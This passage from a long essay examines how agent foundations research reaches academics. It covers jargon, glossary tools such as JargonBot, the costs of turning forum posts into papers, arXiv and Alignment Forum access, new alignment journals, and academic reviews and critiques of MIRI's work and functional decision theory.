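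The calculation also compares the insiders' term only with having no term at all. If academics already have a name for the idea, insiders could use it and save the same 1,000 minutes. Suppose ten of the 40 newcomers know the academic name. The time spent learning falls from 600 minutes to 450, and the net time saved rises from 400 to 550. By this calculation, "program equilibrium" was a better name than "quining cooperation".

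Better explanations would also help. If a good definition cuts the learning time from 15 minutes to five, newcomers spend a total of 200 minutes learning the term, and the net saving doubles to 800 minutes. Only newcomers who stay long enough to read the definition benefit.

### Do definitions remove the cost?

Bullock and colleagues tested definitions in the same experiment. Half of their participants could see an explanation of any technical term by moving the mouse over it. This made no detectable difference to how easy people found the paragraphs. Shulman concluded that authors have to do more than define their terms.

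That conclusion goes a bit too far. The team measured how easy the reading felt but not how much people understood. One item on their scale asked whether the terms felt familiar, and looking up a word for the first time doesn't make it familiar. Participants also didn't have to look at the definitions. Those with access to definitions supported the technologies 0.22 points more on the seven-point scale, so the definitions may have been of some use.

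The hidden definitions used the same wording as the plain version of the text. The explanation "more precise and less shaky" made reading easier when it was in the sentence, but not when readers had to look it up. This favours explaining terms in the text over supplying a glossary. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko made a similar request, for articles that people could read without first working through earlier posts.

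An author can't always replace a term with a plain phrase. Tremor reduction can be explained in a few words, but a plain account of infra-Bayesianism would take pages, and the author would need the term again in the next paragraph. A reasonable compromise is to define the term where it first appears, as Kosoy did with "cartesian cybernetic framework", so that readers don't have to follow a link.

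JargonBot, the automatic glossary that LessWrong introduced in 2024, also showed its explanations when readers hovered over a term. At first, the site sent a draft to a language model every time it was saved by an author with at least 100 karma (points for well-received contributions). Readers could also switch on explanations that the author hadn't approved, with a warning that these were "AI slop". According to *JargonBot Beta Test*, the tool highlighted each term only the first time it appeared, and readers could check whether a person or a model had written the explanation.

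Some users objected almost immediately. One pointed out that people keep private material in drafts, including ideas that might help somebody build more dangerous AI, and may not trust the companies that run language models. The team agreed and stopped automatically generating explanations for drafts. Another user didn't want AI text attached to anybody's post without their consent, and argued that nobody was responsible for an explanation the author hadn't checked. The staff member in charge offered to take responsibility, but the user thought this could only mean stepping in after something had gone badly wrong.

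Others complained about the explanations themselves. The tool described an "ultracontribution", an object in Kosoy's theory, as something mathematical that represents uncertainty over probability. One reader noticed that this explains what an ultracontribution is for but doesn't define it. A mathematician would want the definition, and a vague paraphrase might do harm by making them think there isn't one. The staff member suggested including an example equation for such terms.

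The staff member also hoped that JargonBot would one day adjust to its readers. Newcomers might want "Bayesian" explained, but the explanation would annoy long-standing users. In *Breaking the Curse of Knowledge*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in online meetings. Their system, ParseJargon, transcribes speech and uses a language model to explain terms while people are still talking. In a controlled study, they compared a version that defined the same terms for everybody with one that was given a single sentence about each listener's background.

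Even that one sentence helped. Listeners who had the personalised version understood more and were more engaged, because it better identified the terms they didn't know. Song and colleagues later added ways for listeners to correct the system during a meeting and to carry a personal glossary from one meeting to the next. They ran simulations on data from the first study to test how well these additions would identify unfamiliar terms.

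This may also partly explain the disappointing result with hidden definitions, since Bullock and colleagues offered everyone the same ones. Readers of agent foundations have more varied backgrounds than most. A logician needs no help with Peano arithmetic but may never have heard of Newcomb's problem, and the reverse would be true of many philosophers. A reader can now give a language model a post, describe their own training and ask for only the missing background. They can also ask follow-up questions, which is difficult during a meeting.

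A smooth explanation could still satisfy a reader who hasn't understood it, as the term "charged leptons" did. A reading aid could easily include the remedy that worked for Cruz and Lombrozo's participants. After explaining a term, it could ask the reader to put the idea in their own words and then point out what they had missed.

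## Forum posts and papers compared

Issa Rice spent less than 20 hours writing an Alignment Forum post about why people work on agent foundations, having already done most of the reading and thinking for another project. Rice and David Manheim, who had also worked on the Goodhart's law preprint, then turned the post into a paper, which took Rice another 89 hours and Manheim perhaps 20 to 60. They put the paper on arXiv, a free archive where mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before journal review.

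According to Manheim, a lot of the conversion time went into extra text, figures and citations, which improved the piece. He said that changing to a scholarly style and struggling with margins and diagrams didn't improve it. He also estimated the hours for two other conversions.

| Work | Before conversion | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Rice on agent foundations | Under 20 hours of writing | About 110 to 150 hours |
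| Goodhart's law | Under 300 hours, plus about 50 of discussion | About 100 hours |
| Report of a large project on modelling AI risk | Probably close to 3,000 hours | A few dozen hours of paid editing |

Apart from Rice's log, these figures are rough guesses, but they suggest that converting a big project into a paper takes no longer than converting a small one. Conversion therefore adds relatively little work to a long project but a lot to a short post. Converting Rice's post into a paper took at least five times as long as writing the post.

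### Checking, correction and credit

Most forum posts have no literature review because nobody requires one. LessWrong users discussed "quining cooperation" without knowing that academics had already studied it, until Slepnev came across the papers by accident. A referee who knew some game theory might have told them years earlier.

Posts get comments, often within hours, from whoever is most interested. *Proceedings of ILIAD* describes this as an advantage over journals, where an editor has to guess who would referee well. But nobody has to read a post, and according to Riedel and MacKinlay's Alignment Journal, work on forums often gets no deep expert review unless it is very popular.

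Even a well-known idea can go without published proofs for a long time. Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, partly in response to Yudkowsky, who had asked roughly whether an agent following a given decision theory would choose to keep it. According to a later paper by Demski, the first published proofs that an updateless agent would do so date from 2025, so for 16 years researchers had no published proof to cite. Demski found the proofs unsatisfying because they relied on strong assumptions.

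A forum is a better place than a journal for an idea that its author may soon abandon. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the forum welcomes anything a researcher would mention to a colleague in the lab. Few journals would publish most of that, and a quick reply on the forum can save the author weeks of work.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in any other field. That is a serious delay for someone testing current AI models. It matters less for a finished proof, such as the one showing that FairBot cooperates with its copy, because the proof will still hold when it is published.

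Mathematicians also already have a quick way to publish, which is to post papers on arXiv. The mathematician Tanya Khovanova (2013) used to post a paper there, wait a week for comments and then send it to a journal. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture on arXiv and never submitted it to a journal. A mathematician is therefore unlikely to object to a result just because no referee has seen it.

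Authors can correct a post in minutes, so the text somebody cited may have changed. Readers may also disagree about whether a correction went far enough. One LessWrong user argued that many posts could easily go on arXiv, and later added other people's warnings about rejected submissions. A reader of the revised version still thought it gave a false impression. Journals normally leave a published article unchanged and publish corrections separately.

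Papers have a clearer advantage when people search for earlier work. One former consultant who summarised research for governments and companies almost always left out anything that Google Scholar or a publication archive didn't list. The Goodhart's law paper collected seven citations in its first year and about 50 more afterwards. Rice's paper had no citations that Google could find by the year after it appeared. Manheim still thought it worth having as a more authoritative reference, but the extra 110 to 150 hours had not yet brought it visible academic attention.

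Citations are an imperfect measure of influence. The economist Robin Hanson has about 100 academic publications and some 3,000 blog posts, and one longtime reader was sure the posts had mattered far more. Hanson could write them without risking his career because he also had the publications. An unknown researcher who writes only posts may influence many people and still have little to show a hiring committee.

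### Do confidence labels work?

IanWS complained that confidence labels such as "epistemic status" let authors say whatever they like. That complaint fits some labels better than others. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a survey of research programmes, carries a warning that nobody has read all the material and that the text probably contains more than ten inaccurate claims, along with a request for readers to point out omissions and errors. Somebody could check the warning by counting the errors.

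That label still doesn't help a reader decide which claims to doubt. The survey is more helpful where it marks a particular claim "low confidence", such as the claim that research on the inner workings of AI models probably has enough people by now, because a reader can then discount that claim and keep the rest.

David Reinstein, who runs a project that evaluates research in public, described a tool for finding open questions in forum posts as "early stage" and asked whether anybody was doing it better elsewhere. That is a useful way to ask for help with software. If a theoretical argument were labelled "early stage", readers would learn almost nothing, because they still wouldn't know which step was weak or how likely the conclusion was to be wrong.

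Nobody seems to have checked whether claims with confident labels hold up better than claims with doubtful ones. Until somebody does, the best way to judge a label is by whether it commits the author to anything. "I'm 70% sure, and I haven't checked the second lemma" does, because a reader can check the lemma. IanWS is right to complain about essays that are labeled "Epistemic status: speculative" but then state everything flatly, since that label commits the author to nothing. Academic authors can create a similar problem by putting their doubts in a last paragraph that few people reach. The Alignment Journal requires authors to state caveats as prominently as their seriousness deserves, in the abstract if necessary.

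### Three reasons for not publishing

Transformer summarizes three reasons that researchers outside universities gave Krueger: they already work with everybody they want to talk to, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy and nobody wants to do it.

The first reason doesn't account for what people outside the group may already know. One outsider who followed LessWrong thought "semiotic physics", which applies the mathematics of complex systems to language models, was a very important subject. But the people discussing it there wrote as though nobody had tried this before, although others had.

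Lack of skill is easier to fix. One researcher paid about $200 to have a post typeset in LaTeX, the software most mathematicians use for papers. The ILIAD editors offered to convert accepted work, and language models have since made conversion much easier. But formatting accounts for only part of the hours in Manheim's examples, since someone still has to find the earlier literature and explain how the new result differs from it.

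The most serious reason to skip writing papers is lack of time, especially for people who expect AI to become extremely powerful soon. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects this within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." That reasoning is coherent, but it also casts doubt on the value of agent foundations itself, because theoretical work often takes longer than two years to become useful. Researchers who think there is enough time for the theory to matter can probably find time to write some papers.

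### The dispute over arXiv

A preprint seems a reasonable compromise, since it needs no referees and shows up in academic searches. The LessWrong user who recommended arXiv thought preparing a post could sometimes be as easy as making a PDF, and submitting it could take less than an hour. Another person, with 28 papers on arXiv, usually needed less than 15 minutes and had never had trouble with the moderators.

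One researcher had written a respected post on "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. When they submitted the post to arXiv as a PDF, the moderators rejected it as a "blog post". The moderators then rejected a properly typeset version without explanation, although one of them had apparently liked the content. Byrnes had a similar experience with a PDF of his series on brain-like AI. He suspected that the problem was the single-column format, the casual tone with funny pictures, or the mixture of subjects, and he put the PDF on another archive, OSF.

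Other authors had less trouble. One formatted a Word document to look like a LaTeX paper, and it was accepted without difficulty. Manheim had posted without a university affiliation, and even had a paper accepted that he later considered "poorly researched garbage". Another commenter thought the moderators especially disliked independent researchers without a PhD, but Manheim's experience counts against a strict rule of that kind.

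The argument resumed in the comments on *Publish or perish*. One person thought arXiv's moderators had made it fairly clear that they didn't want LessWrong posts. The person who had made the original recommendation asked where that idea came from, and replied that the advice was for posts good enough to belong on arXiv at all, a fair number of which already looked like papers. The recommendation had also included a warning that other posts might need reformatting and could still be rejected. The two were partly talking about different things. arXiv does accept thoroughly rewritten posts, such as Rice's, but quickly converted ones may or may not get in. One commenter's rule of thumb was that work that took under 300 hours probably doesn't belong on arXiv, though even the Goodhart's law post might not have met that standard.

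None of this shows that arXiv is prejudiced against the rationalist community. Khovanova, an established user who was not adapting a forum post, complained in 2013 that the moderators were getting harsher. The moderators also don't give feedback on rejected work, so authors can't tell whether the problem was the typesetting or the ideas. Academics have an advantage when submitting, because first-time authors may need an endorsement from somebody who has already published on the site, and a university email address is often enough to avoid needing one.

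### Getting into the Alignment Forum

Academics can find the Alignment Forum just as hard to join. Peter Hase, then partway through a PhD on interpreting machine learning models, described his attempts in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* (2021). He applied twice in 2020 and again by April 2021, but never got a reply. During that time, he and Owen Shen wrote a review that summarised 70 papers. Shen was a member and could post it, but Hase couldn't reply to comments on it.

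An administrator apologised and explained that the last part was a bug. The rest was mostly deliberate. The staff didn't answer applications and only considered them when deciding whom to invite. The administrator compared membership to being an editor, because members can promote other people's posts. The staff had considered Hase and decided he didn't yet qualify, though the administrator admitted to a possible blind spot about his subject. Before the forum launched, nearly all the researchers the staff consulted said they wouldn't take part in an open one.

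A moderator wrote in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* that people could get in by writing good comments on LessWrong, by attending certain events, or by being "someone whose name I recognize" for good alignment work. The moderator also said that for a while nobody had been paying attention to new members.

Hase thought it had been easier to get one of his safety papers into an AI conference than to get the review onto the forum. The administrator thought the forum was far more open than academia, because anyone could comment through LessWrong and get an answer at once, whereas it was close to impossible to comment on a published paper.

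Both comparisons are fair, but a professor would probably agree with Hase. Anyone can submit a paper to a conference, even if few get in. A professor who followed a link to the Alignment Forum in 2021 and logged in to comment learned only that an administrator had to approve them first, not that they could reply on LessWrong. One researcher in the discussion came to agree that the forum was easier to write for than academic journals, but still expected academics to believe the opposite. Another thought academics would find commenting on LessWrong low-status and unlike a real academic discussion.

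The forum opened its submission queue, with the three-day limit on decisions, in August 2021. Posts in the queue appear on LessWrong immediately, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *AF Non Member Submission Success*, the notice that non-members see after submitting. The queue fixes the lack of response that Hase encountered, but the forum is still associated with LessWrong, which he thought newcomers would take for a site about rationality. He also wrote, in 2021, that candidates for professorships avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in job talks because it would lose them an offer. The subject has since become much more respectable, but a LessWrong post still doesn't count as a publication on a CV.

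### The ILIAD proceedings

The organisers of the ILIAD conferences tried to combine the forum post and the paper. About 120 people attended the first conference in 2024, and the editors worried mainly that too few would submit papers. Enough did, and the editors were happy with the quality, but the nine papers took them more than eight months.

They blamed this partly on how they chose referees. Each author had to review two other submissions, assigned at random and often outside their expertise. The editors had little experience and other priorities, and they struggled to apply a consistent standard. The group had complained about slow journals, but its own was slow too, which suggests that some of the delay in academic publishing comes from the difficulty of careful reading rather than from stuffy institutions.

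For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the editors offered referees $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One referee per accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses. The total came to about $850 a paper. First reports arrived promptly, but later replies were slow. The conference also set deadlines, so the editors couldn't tell how much the money had helped. They had expected conflict between authors and referees over the summaries but saw very little.

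Demski's paper on updateless decision theory was one of those they accepted. Daniel Herrmann explains in his summary that Demski first tries to define exactly what makes a decision problem "fair", in roughly Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. Demski then proves that, in certain fair problems, an updateless agent that expects to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. Herrmann warns that the theorems need strong assumptions, the notation is dense, and readers who want surprising mathematics may be disappointed. He adds that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals, so it can't easily settle the dispute between them.

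Herrmann's review is far more useful to an outsider than an epistemic status. The editors had told referees to describe a paper's deficiencies instead of just calling it weak, and Herrmann did. A philosopher could decide from his summary whether to read the paper. The paper's abstract is much harder to follow. Although the paper was reviewed, the abstract still mentions "agent boundaries", "Cartesian Frames" and "Finite Factored Sets" without explaining them.

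### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal continues the experiment on a larger scale. Eight senior editors make its scholarly decisions: Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, Daniel Murfet, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy. Several are established academics with no background in agent foundations. Hadfield-Menell once gave up on arguing with the LessWrong community. He will now help judge its papers alongside Kosoy, who invented infra-Bayesianism. The advisers include Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

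One possible pay scale for referees, published in April 2026, was

Pay = q × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for writing the summary

where q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, one week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500. The managing editors thought about $3,000 a paper was reasonable, since the research itself typically costs $50,000 to $200,000. They also worried that other academics might see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money.

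The Journal has moved closer to academic custom in other ways. In 2025 the ILIAD editors considered letting authors update published papers almost instantly, but by September 2026 the Journal had settled on a permanent version that authors can't publish in another journal. Authors must also first post their paper on arXiv or one of four other archives. OSF isn't one of them, so someone in Byrnes's position would have to try another archive or ask for an exception.

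Its editors especially welcome decision theory and agent foundations. A paper should make a claim that would still matter without any particular AI model or dataset, such as a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The editors will also consider work that translates or combines existing ideas, even if it isn't strictly new, so an author could submit a forum idea carefully restated in academic terms.

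Soon after the first announcement, a reader asked whether the Journal would take very speculative philosophy. An editor replied that this was risky because appearing even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal. The published scope does cover moral philosophy, including questions about what moral claims mean, and Lazar is a philosopher. But the editors will reject essays that set out a research agenda or a position without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. That rules out a lot of what people post on LessWrong, including many posts explaining why agent foundations matters.

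*The Alignment Journal* first invited selected authors, then opened to everybody on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). Its homepage then listed four papers under review and none published, and none seems to have been published by early December. Six weeks is too soon to call this a failure, even though the managing editors had once hoped to publish papers about a month after submission.

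Four submissions and the two conference issues show that some authors want peer review enough to do the extra work, but not that many do. Most of the conference authors had already come to an alignment event. Authors evidently don't have to choose between papers and forum posts. One of the four papers extends a theorem that sufficiently capable agents must contain a model of their world. A research fellow at Dovetail had introduced himself in LessWrong's *Open Thread Winter 2025/26* as working on the same problem, and Dovetail likes its fellows to write up their work as posts.

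Another of the four, on the danger of pursuing a slightly wrong version of human values, recommends "quantilizers" in its abstract without defining them. The term comes from MIRI and refers to systems that choose at random among their better options instead of always taking the best. If the paper gets a referee, they may well ask for a definition. The four papers needed nine referees in total and had found three, and the homepage doesn't show whether any of the three came from outside the field.

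## What academics said after reading the work

In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was deciding how much money to give MIRI. It found MIRI's research hard to judge, so it asked outside experts to read some of it closely. MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, all from its agent foundations programme. MIRI favoured work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request, so these weren't necessarily the papers most likely to impress outside readers.

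Seven computer science professors and one graduate student wrote outside reviews for the funder, Open Philanthropy, and four of its technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) also wrote reviews. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five of the outside reviews and four by advisers, on the three papers that MIRI had finished.

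The outside reviewers assessed whether each paper was new, correct and significant, whether it built on the right earlier work, and how long somebody else would need to get similar results. They also answered a question about whether others could understand the paper and build on it, which gave them a direct opportunity to criticize the writing. The advisers mainly judged whether the problem mattered for AI safety and whether the paper helped to solve it.

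### Nine reviews of three papers

The best-received paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns software that checks a mathematical proof before installing a new version of itself. Gödel showed that a consistent logical system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so a program can't simply certify a successor that reasons by the same rules. Fallenstein and Kumar built a partial workaround in HOL, an established system for computer-checked proofs. Software that has to go through n updates starts by assuming that n extremely large infinite sets exist, and each update uses up one assumption.

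The outside reviewer called the paper "exceptionally well-written" and guessed that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. The paper had already appeared at an academic conference on theorem proving, and Kumar was a major contributor to HOL. The two advisers who read it were much less enthusiastic about its use for safety. They expected real AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb or probabilities, and doubted that such systems would run into Gödel's obstacle. Writing in the language of an academic field had evidently helped impress a reviewer from that field, but it didn't strengthen the argument that the problem matters.

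The second paper, *Inductive Coherence*, was about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It describes an algorithm M that takes a statement f and a number n, and whose answers settle down to a probability as n grows:

M(n, f) → P(f)

The answers also have to converge along certain sequences of statements in which each implies the next. Both outside reviewers understood the problem, and one explained it using a distant digit of pi, but they didn't think the solution was very useful. One asked why anybody should care about those sequences, and pointed out that a person who has to decide soon must use M(n, f) for a small n and probably can't tell how far it is from the final value.

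The running time was another problem, because it grows double-exponentially. If the algorithm took 2^(2^n) steps, for example, it would need about 4 billion steps at n = 5 and 18 billion billion at n = 6. The reviewer found the paper clearly written and the theorems apparently correct. But the reviewer had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers, and thought their authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The other reviewer wanted the abstract to state the main result precisely, and asked for natural examples where the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones don't.

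The third paper fared worst. In it, Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor studied a learner that predicts the results of computations but may have to wait longer and longer to find out whether it was right. One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof and listed nine publications on learning from delayed feedback, some of which the paper had missed. The reviewer thought the existing framework for such learning would have been enough, without a new version in "unclear notation and definitions".

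The second reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, while the first had estimated a couple of weeks for an expert and longer to write them up correctly. Both were chosen for their expertise, but they didn't know all the same literature. The second believed that nobody had studied unbounded delays before, while the first said a theorem from 2013 already covered them.

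Sorting the remarks takes some judgement, but a rough count looks like this.

| Remark | Outside reviews (of 5) | Advisers' reviews (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Notation or terms unclear or non-standard | 1 | 1 |
| Motivation missing or poorly explained | 3 | 3 |
| Earlier work missing, or perhaps unknown to the authors | 3 | 1 |
| Proofs not rigorous enough | 2 | 0 |
| Doubts about significance or relevance | 4 | 4 |
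| Praise for the writing | 3 | 1 |

Only two of the nine complained about notation or terms, and one of them, an adviser, had understood the results without too much difficulty. The complaints about motivation are better evidence of a barrier. The same adviser had to guess why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, and added another reason to the review after talking to the other reviewers. So a conversation could supply something missing from the paper, but the adviser still thought the paper contributed little.

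Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI's work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the HOL paper. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It gave MIRI $500,000, but could have given $1.5 million a year for two years if its verdict had been more favourable.

Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk for the funder, had spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and had talked with MIRI's staff many times. Even so, the funder wasn't confident that it fully understood the research. Very few academics would spend 100 hours on somebody else's research agenda without being paid to. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. That may be because the work looks better to people who understand it, or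 because people who like such questions spend longer on them.

Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and believed this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem or afraid of being associated with MIRI. The way people at MIRI expressed themselves did do harm, but tidier notation in the papers wouldn't have prevented it.

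### MIRI's reply

MIRI accepted part of the complaint about notation. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, admitted that the notation in the paper on delays "was surely more unusual than it needed to be", because its authors weren't from that subfield. He also agreed that the proof was a bit lax. Taylor wrote clarifications, and MIRI updated the paper.

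One of Soares's answers suggests that some objections to content began as failures of communication. The reviewer who found the gaps had asked why the paper didn't use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper included an example to show that this method fails. In the example, each toss of a fair coin determines a whole run of outcomes. By the end of a run of heads, the method gives heads a probability close to 1, even though a new toss will decide the next run. If Soares is right, an expert missed one of the paper's main points despite reading it closely enough to find errors in its proofs.

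Soares said MIRI deliberately looked for questions that don't suit the established methods of computer science, because deep problems there might turn out to be fairly easy. His examples included the use of Löb's theorem in game theory. He also thought neither of the two papers on logical uncertainty was especially compelling alone. They interested MIRI because the obvious methods for respecting logical relations and for learning from patterns didn't fit together, and attempts to combine them led to the theory of logical induction. A reviewer who saw only one of the papers could hardly have known this.

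The reviewers and Soares judged running time by different standards. The reviewers wanted something a person or machine could use. Soares was comparing the algorithm with older ideal methods of prediction that no computer can carry out, so to him "doubly exponential" mostly meant "computable", which was progress. He attributed much of the disagreement with the advisers to a larger one about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also wrote that it is very hard to pass on the half-formed mathematical intuitions that make one problem seem more promising than another.

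Soares recorded his predictions before the reviews came in. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 60% chance of a lukewarm reception from outsiders, and expected them to find it well written and correct but not quite see what problem it was meant to solve. MIRI evidently knew beforehand, then, that outsiders would struggle with the motivation for its work. The reviews were close to his prediction. Soares was wrong about the HOL paper, which he gave only a 10% chance of a good reception, and he hadn't expected anyone to find serious technical flaws.

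Yudkowsky had warned the funder that reviewers who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think they could have come up with the techniques that eventually make AI safe, because he thought those techniques would probably have very simple cores. This is a fair point about some good ideas, but it isn't a defense of any particular paper, because trivial results also look easy.

### Schwarz's referee report

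Yudkowsky and Soares sent a philosophy journal their paper on functional decision theory, which tells agents to choose the best output for their decision procedure. Schwarz, a decision theorist, refereed it and recommended major revisions. The paper had already been revised once, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz then published his main complaints, separating his reasons for thinking the theory wrong from his reasons for thinking the paper not ready to publish.

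He wrote that disagreeing with the paper was no reason to reject it, because he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads in journals. He thought it made a significant point but wasn't clear enough, wasn't properly situated in the existing literature, and didn't support its main claims with coherent arguments.

None of the complaints Schwarz printed is mainly about a coined term, though he left out some about notation. His most detailed complaint is about the ordinary word "if". Suppose an agent in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem sees that the right-hand box is empty. In normal English, if the agent took only that box, they would get an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes seem to say that the agent would get a million dollars. Elsewhere they ask what would happen if functional decision theory itself recommended taking only that box, in which case the predictor would probably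 have foreseen the choice and filled the box. Schwarz advised them to ask that question throughout.

A more fundamental complaint is that a decision procedure is a mathematical function, so supposing that it gives a different output is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false assumption, including contradictions. By that rule, if the procedure had recommended taking both boxes, one of them would have been empty and also contained a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares had acknowledged this gap in their theory, which rewriting could not fix.

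Schwarz also objected that the draft he refereed didn't mention Gauthier or Justin Fisher, whose "disposition-based decision theory" closely resembles functional decision theory. (The version Yudkowsky and Soares put online does name Gauthier.) He also thought that Yudkowsky and Soares, in criticising causal decision theory, ignored nearly all of its detailed formulations.

Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory itself are easy to follow without the jargon or the Sequences. In one case, a blackmailer who is a very reliable judge of character demands $1 to keep quiet about a secret that would ruin someone. The theory says not to pay, because people who wouldn't pay rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the person is already being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

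In another of his examples, a person knows they would be miserable if they had children, and believes that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the person probably wouldn't exist. The theory therefore advises having children, and its followers end up with worse lives than people who follow causal decision theory.

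In the comments, Schwarz and the defenders wrote in plain English but still disagreed completely. One defender argued that these situations are impossible with a perfect predictor, because a person who would refuse to pay never gets blackmailed. Schwarz answered that he had meant reliable predictors who are sometimes wrong. A LessWrong user called dxu argued that the person facing the blackmailer might be only a hypothetical version of themselves, whose refusal keeps the real person from being blackmailed. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version.

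Schwarz nevertheless gives the best support for the view that the writing matters. He admires many of Yudkowsky's posts and works on the same subject, but has always struggled with what Yudkowsky writes about it. He thought the journal had rejected the paper mainly because the presentation wasn't clear and accurate enough, and denied that it was because the authors were outsiders. He thought a few more rounds of revision could probably have made it publishable. But highly ranked philosophy journals reject more than 95% of submissions, so they turn down most philosophers' papers too.

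### MacAskill and the bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) tried to explain to LessWrong's readers why academics don't take functional decision theory seriously. In his best-known argument, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would choose the right one. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another prediction.

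Functional decision theory recommends the left box. Judged before the prediction, this makes sense. If D is the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death, the expected losses are

Always choose left: 10⁻²⁴ × D

Always choose right: $100

Choosing left is the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶, but the agent can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks any decision theory should respect what he calls "Guaranteed Payoffs", the principle that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one.

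Demski had commented on MacAskill's draft and replied at length under the published version. He compared the agent to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. He thought the theory should be judged by the probabilities that define the problem, which make the bomb almost impossible for someone who would choose left. He accepted that the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares "dropped the ball" by not defining the "fair" problems in which their theory is supposed to do best. He thought updateless decision theory illustrated the main idea more clearly.

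MacAskill's other arguments concern what functional decision theory means. In one example, a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She can do better than chance without running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so the theory would apparently recommend taking both boxes, even though it was invented in large part to support taking only one. Demski replied that taking both might be correct when the prediction is so crude, and that a better theory of logical "what ifs" might settle such cases.

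It can also be unclear whether two machines run the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign where the ordinary one shows a minus. The two calculators are doing the same sums if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, but different sums if it means "negative". Nothing in the machines settles which it is, but functional decision theory requires an answer to determine what depends on the agent's choice. Demski agreed that this was a big challenge, and thought that theories of consciousness based on computation require an answer too.

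Sorting both philosophers' objections by what it would take to answer them shows how much better writing could have done.

| Kind of objection | Example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "If" has two meanings (Schwarz); "achieves more utility" has several (both) | Choosing one meaning and keeping to it |
| Scholarship | Fisher and most versions of causal decision theory missing (Schwarz) | Reading, citing and comparing |
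| Unfinished theory | No account of impossible suppositions (both) or of when two machines run the same procedure (MacAskill) | New research |
| Verdicts | Refusing to pay $1 (Schwarz); choosing the bomb (MacAskill) | Changing the theory, or changing the reader's mind about rational choice |

Critics can be unclear as well. One commenter pointed out that MacAskill hadn't said whether the predictor's simulation of the agent also sees a bomb. If it doesn't, an agent who sees one knows the predictor has made a mistake, and updateless decision theory allows them to take the right box. Schmied later rewrote the case to remove the ambiguity, and the theory's advice was still to take the bomb.

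Schmied also quotes Christiano, who thinks much of academics' lack of interest comes from a disagreement about what decision theory is for and what words such as "right" mean. MacAskill, like Greene, separates judging acts from judging ways of making decisions. He thinks a causal decision theorist can say that it's good to be a cooperative sort of person and still call a particular act of cooperation a mistake. This would settle part of the dispute, because the two sides would be answering different questions, but it would leave open which box the agent facing the bomb should choose.

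### Academic papers since 2024

Philosophers have written about the theory since then. Alexander Kocurek, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, addresses the problem of impossible suppositions in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024). Kocurek accepts causal decision theory and cites both critiques, but argues that the problem is smaller than it looks and can be solved.

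The argument depends on what "the agent's decision procedure" means. The phrase can refer to one particular mathematical function, which couldn't have had a different output. It can also mean whichever function the agent happens to use, just as "the winner of the election" can mean whoever happens to win. In the second sense, an agent can suppose that their procedure recommends one box without supposing anything impossible, because they might have used a different procedure. Schwarz had already asked why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't say something like this.

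Kocurek thinks the second sense suits nearly all human beings, who don't know exactly how they make decisions. The first sense may be needed for an AI that can read its own source code, the kind of agent the theory was originally for. For those cases, Kocurek suggests treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean. This keeps the ordinary rules of probability, but somebody still has to say which changes of meaning are reasonable.

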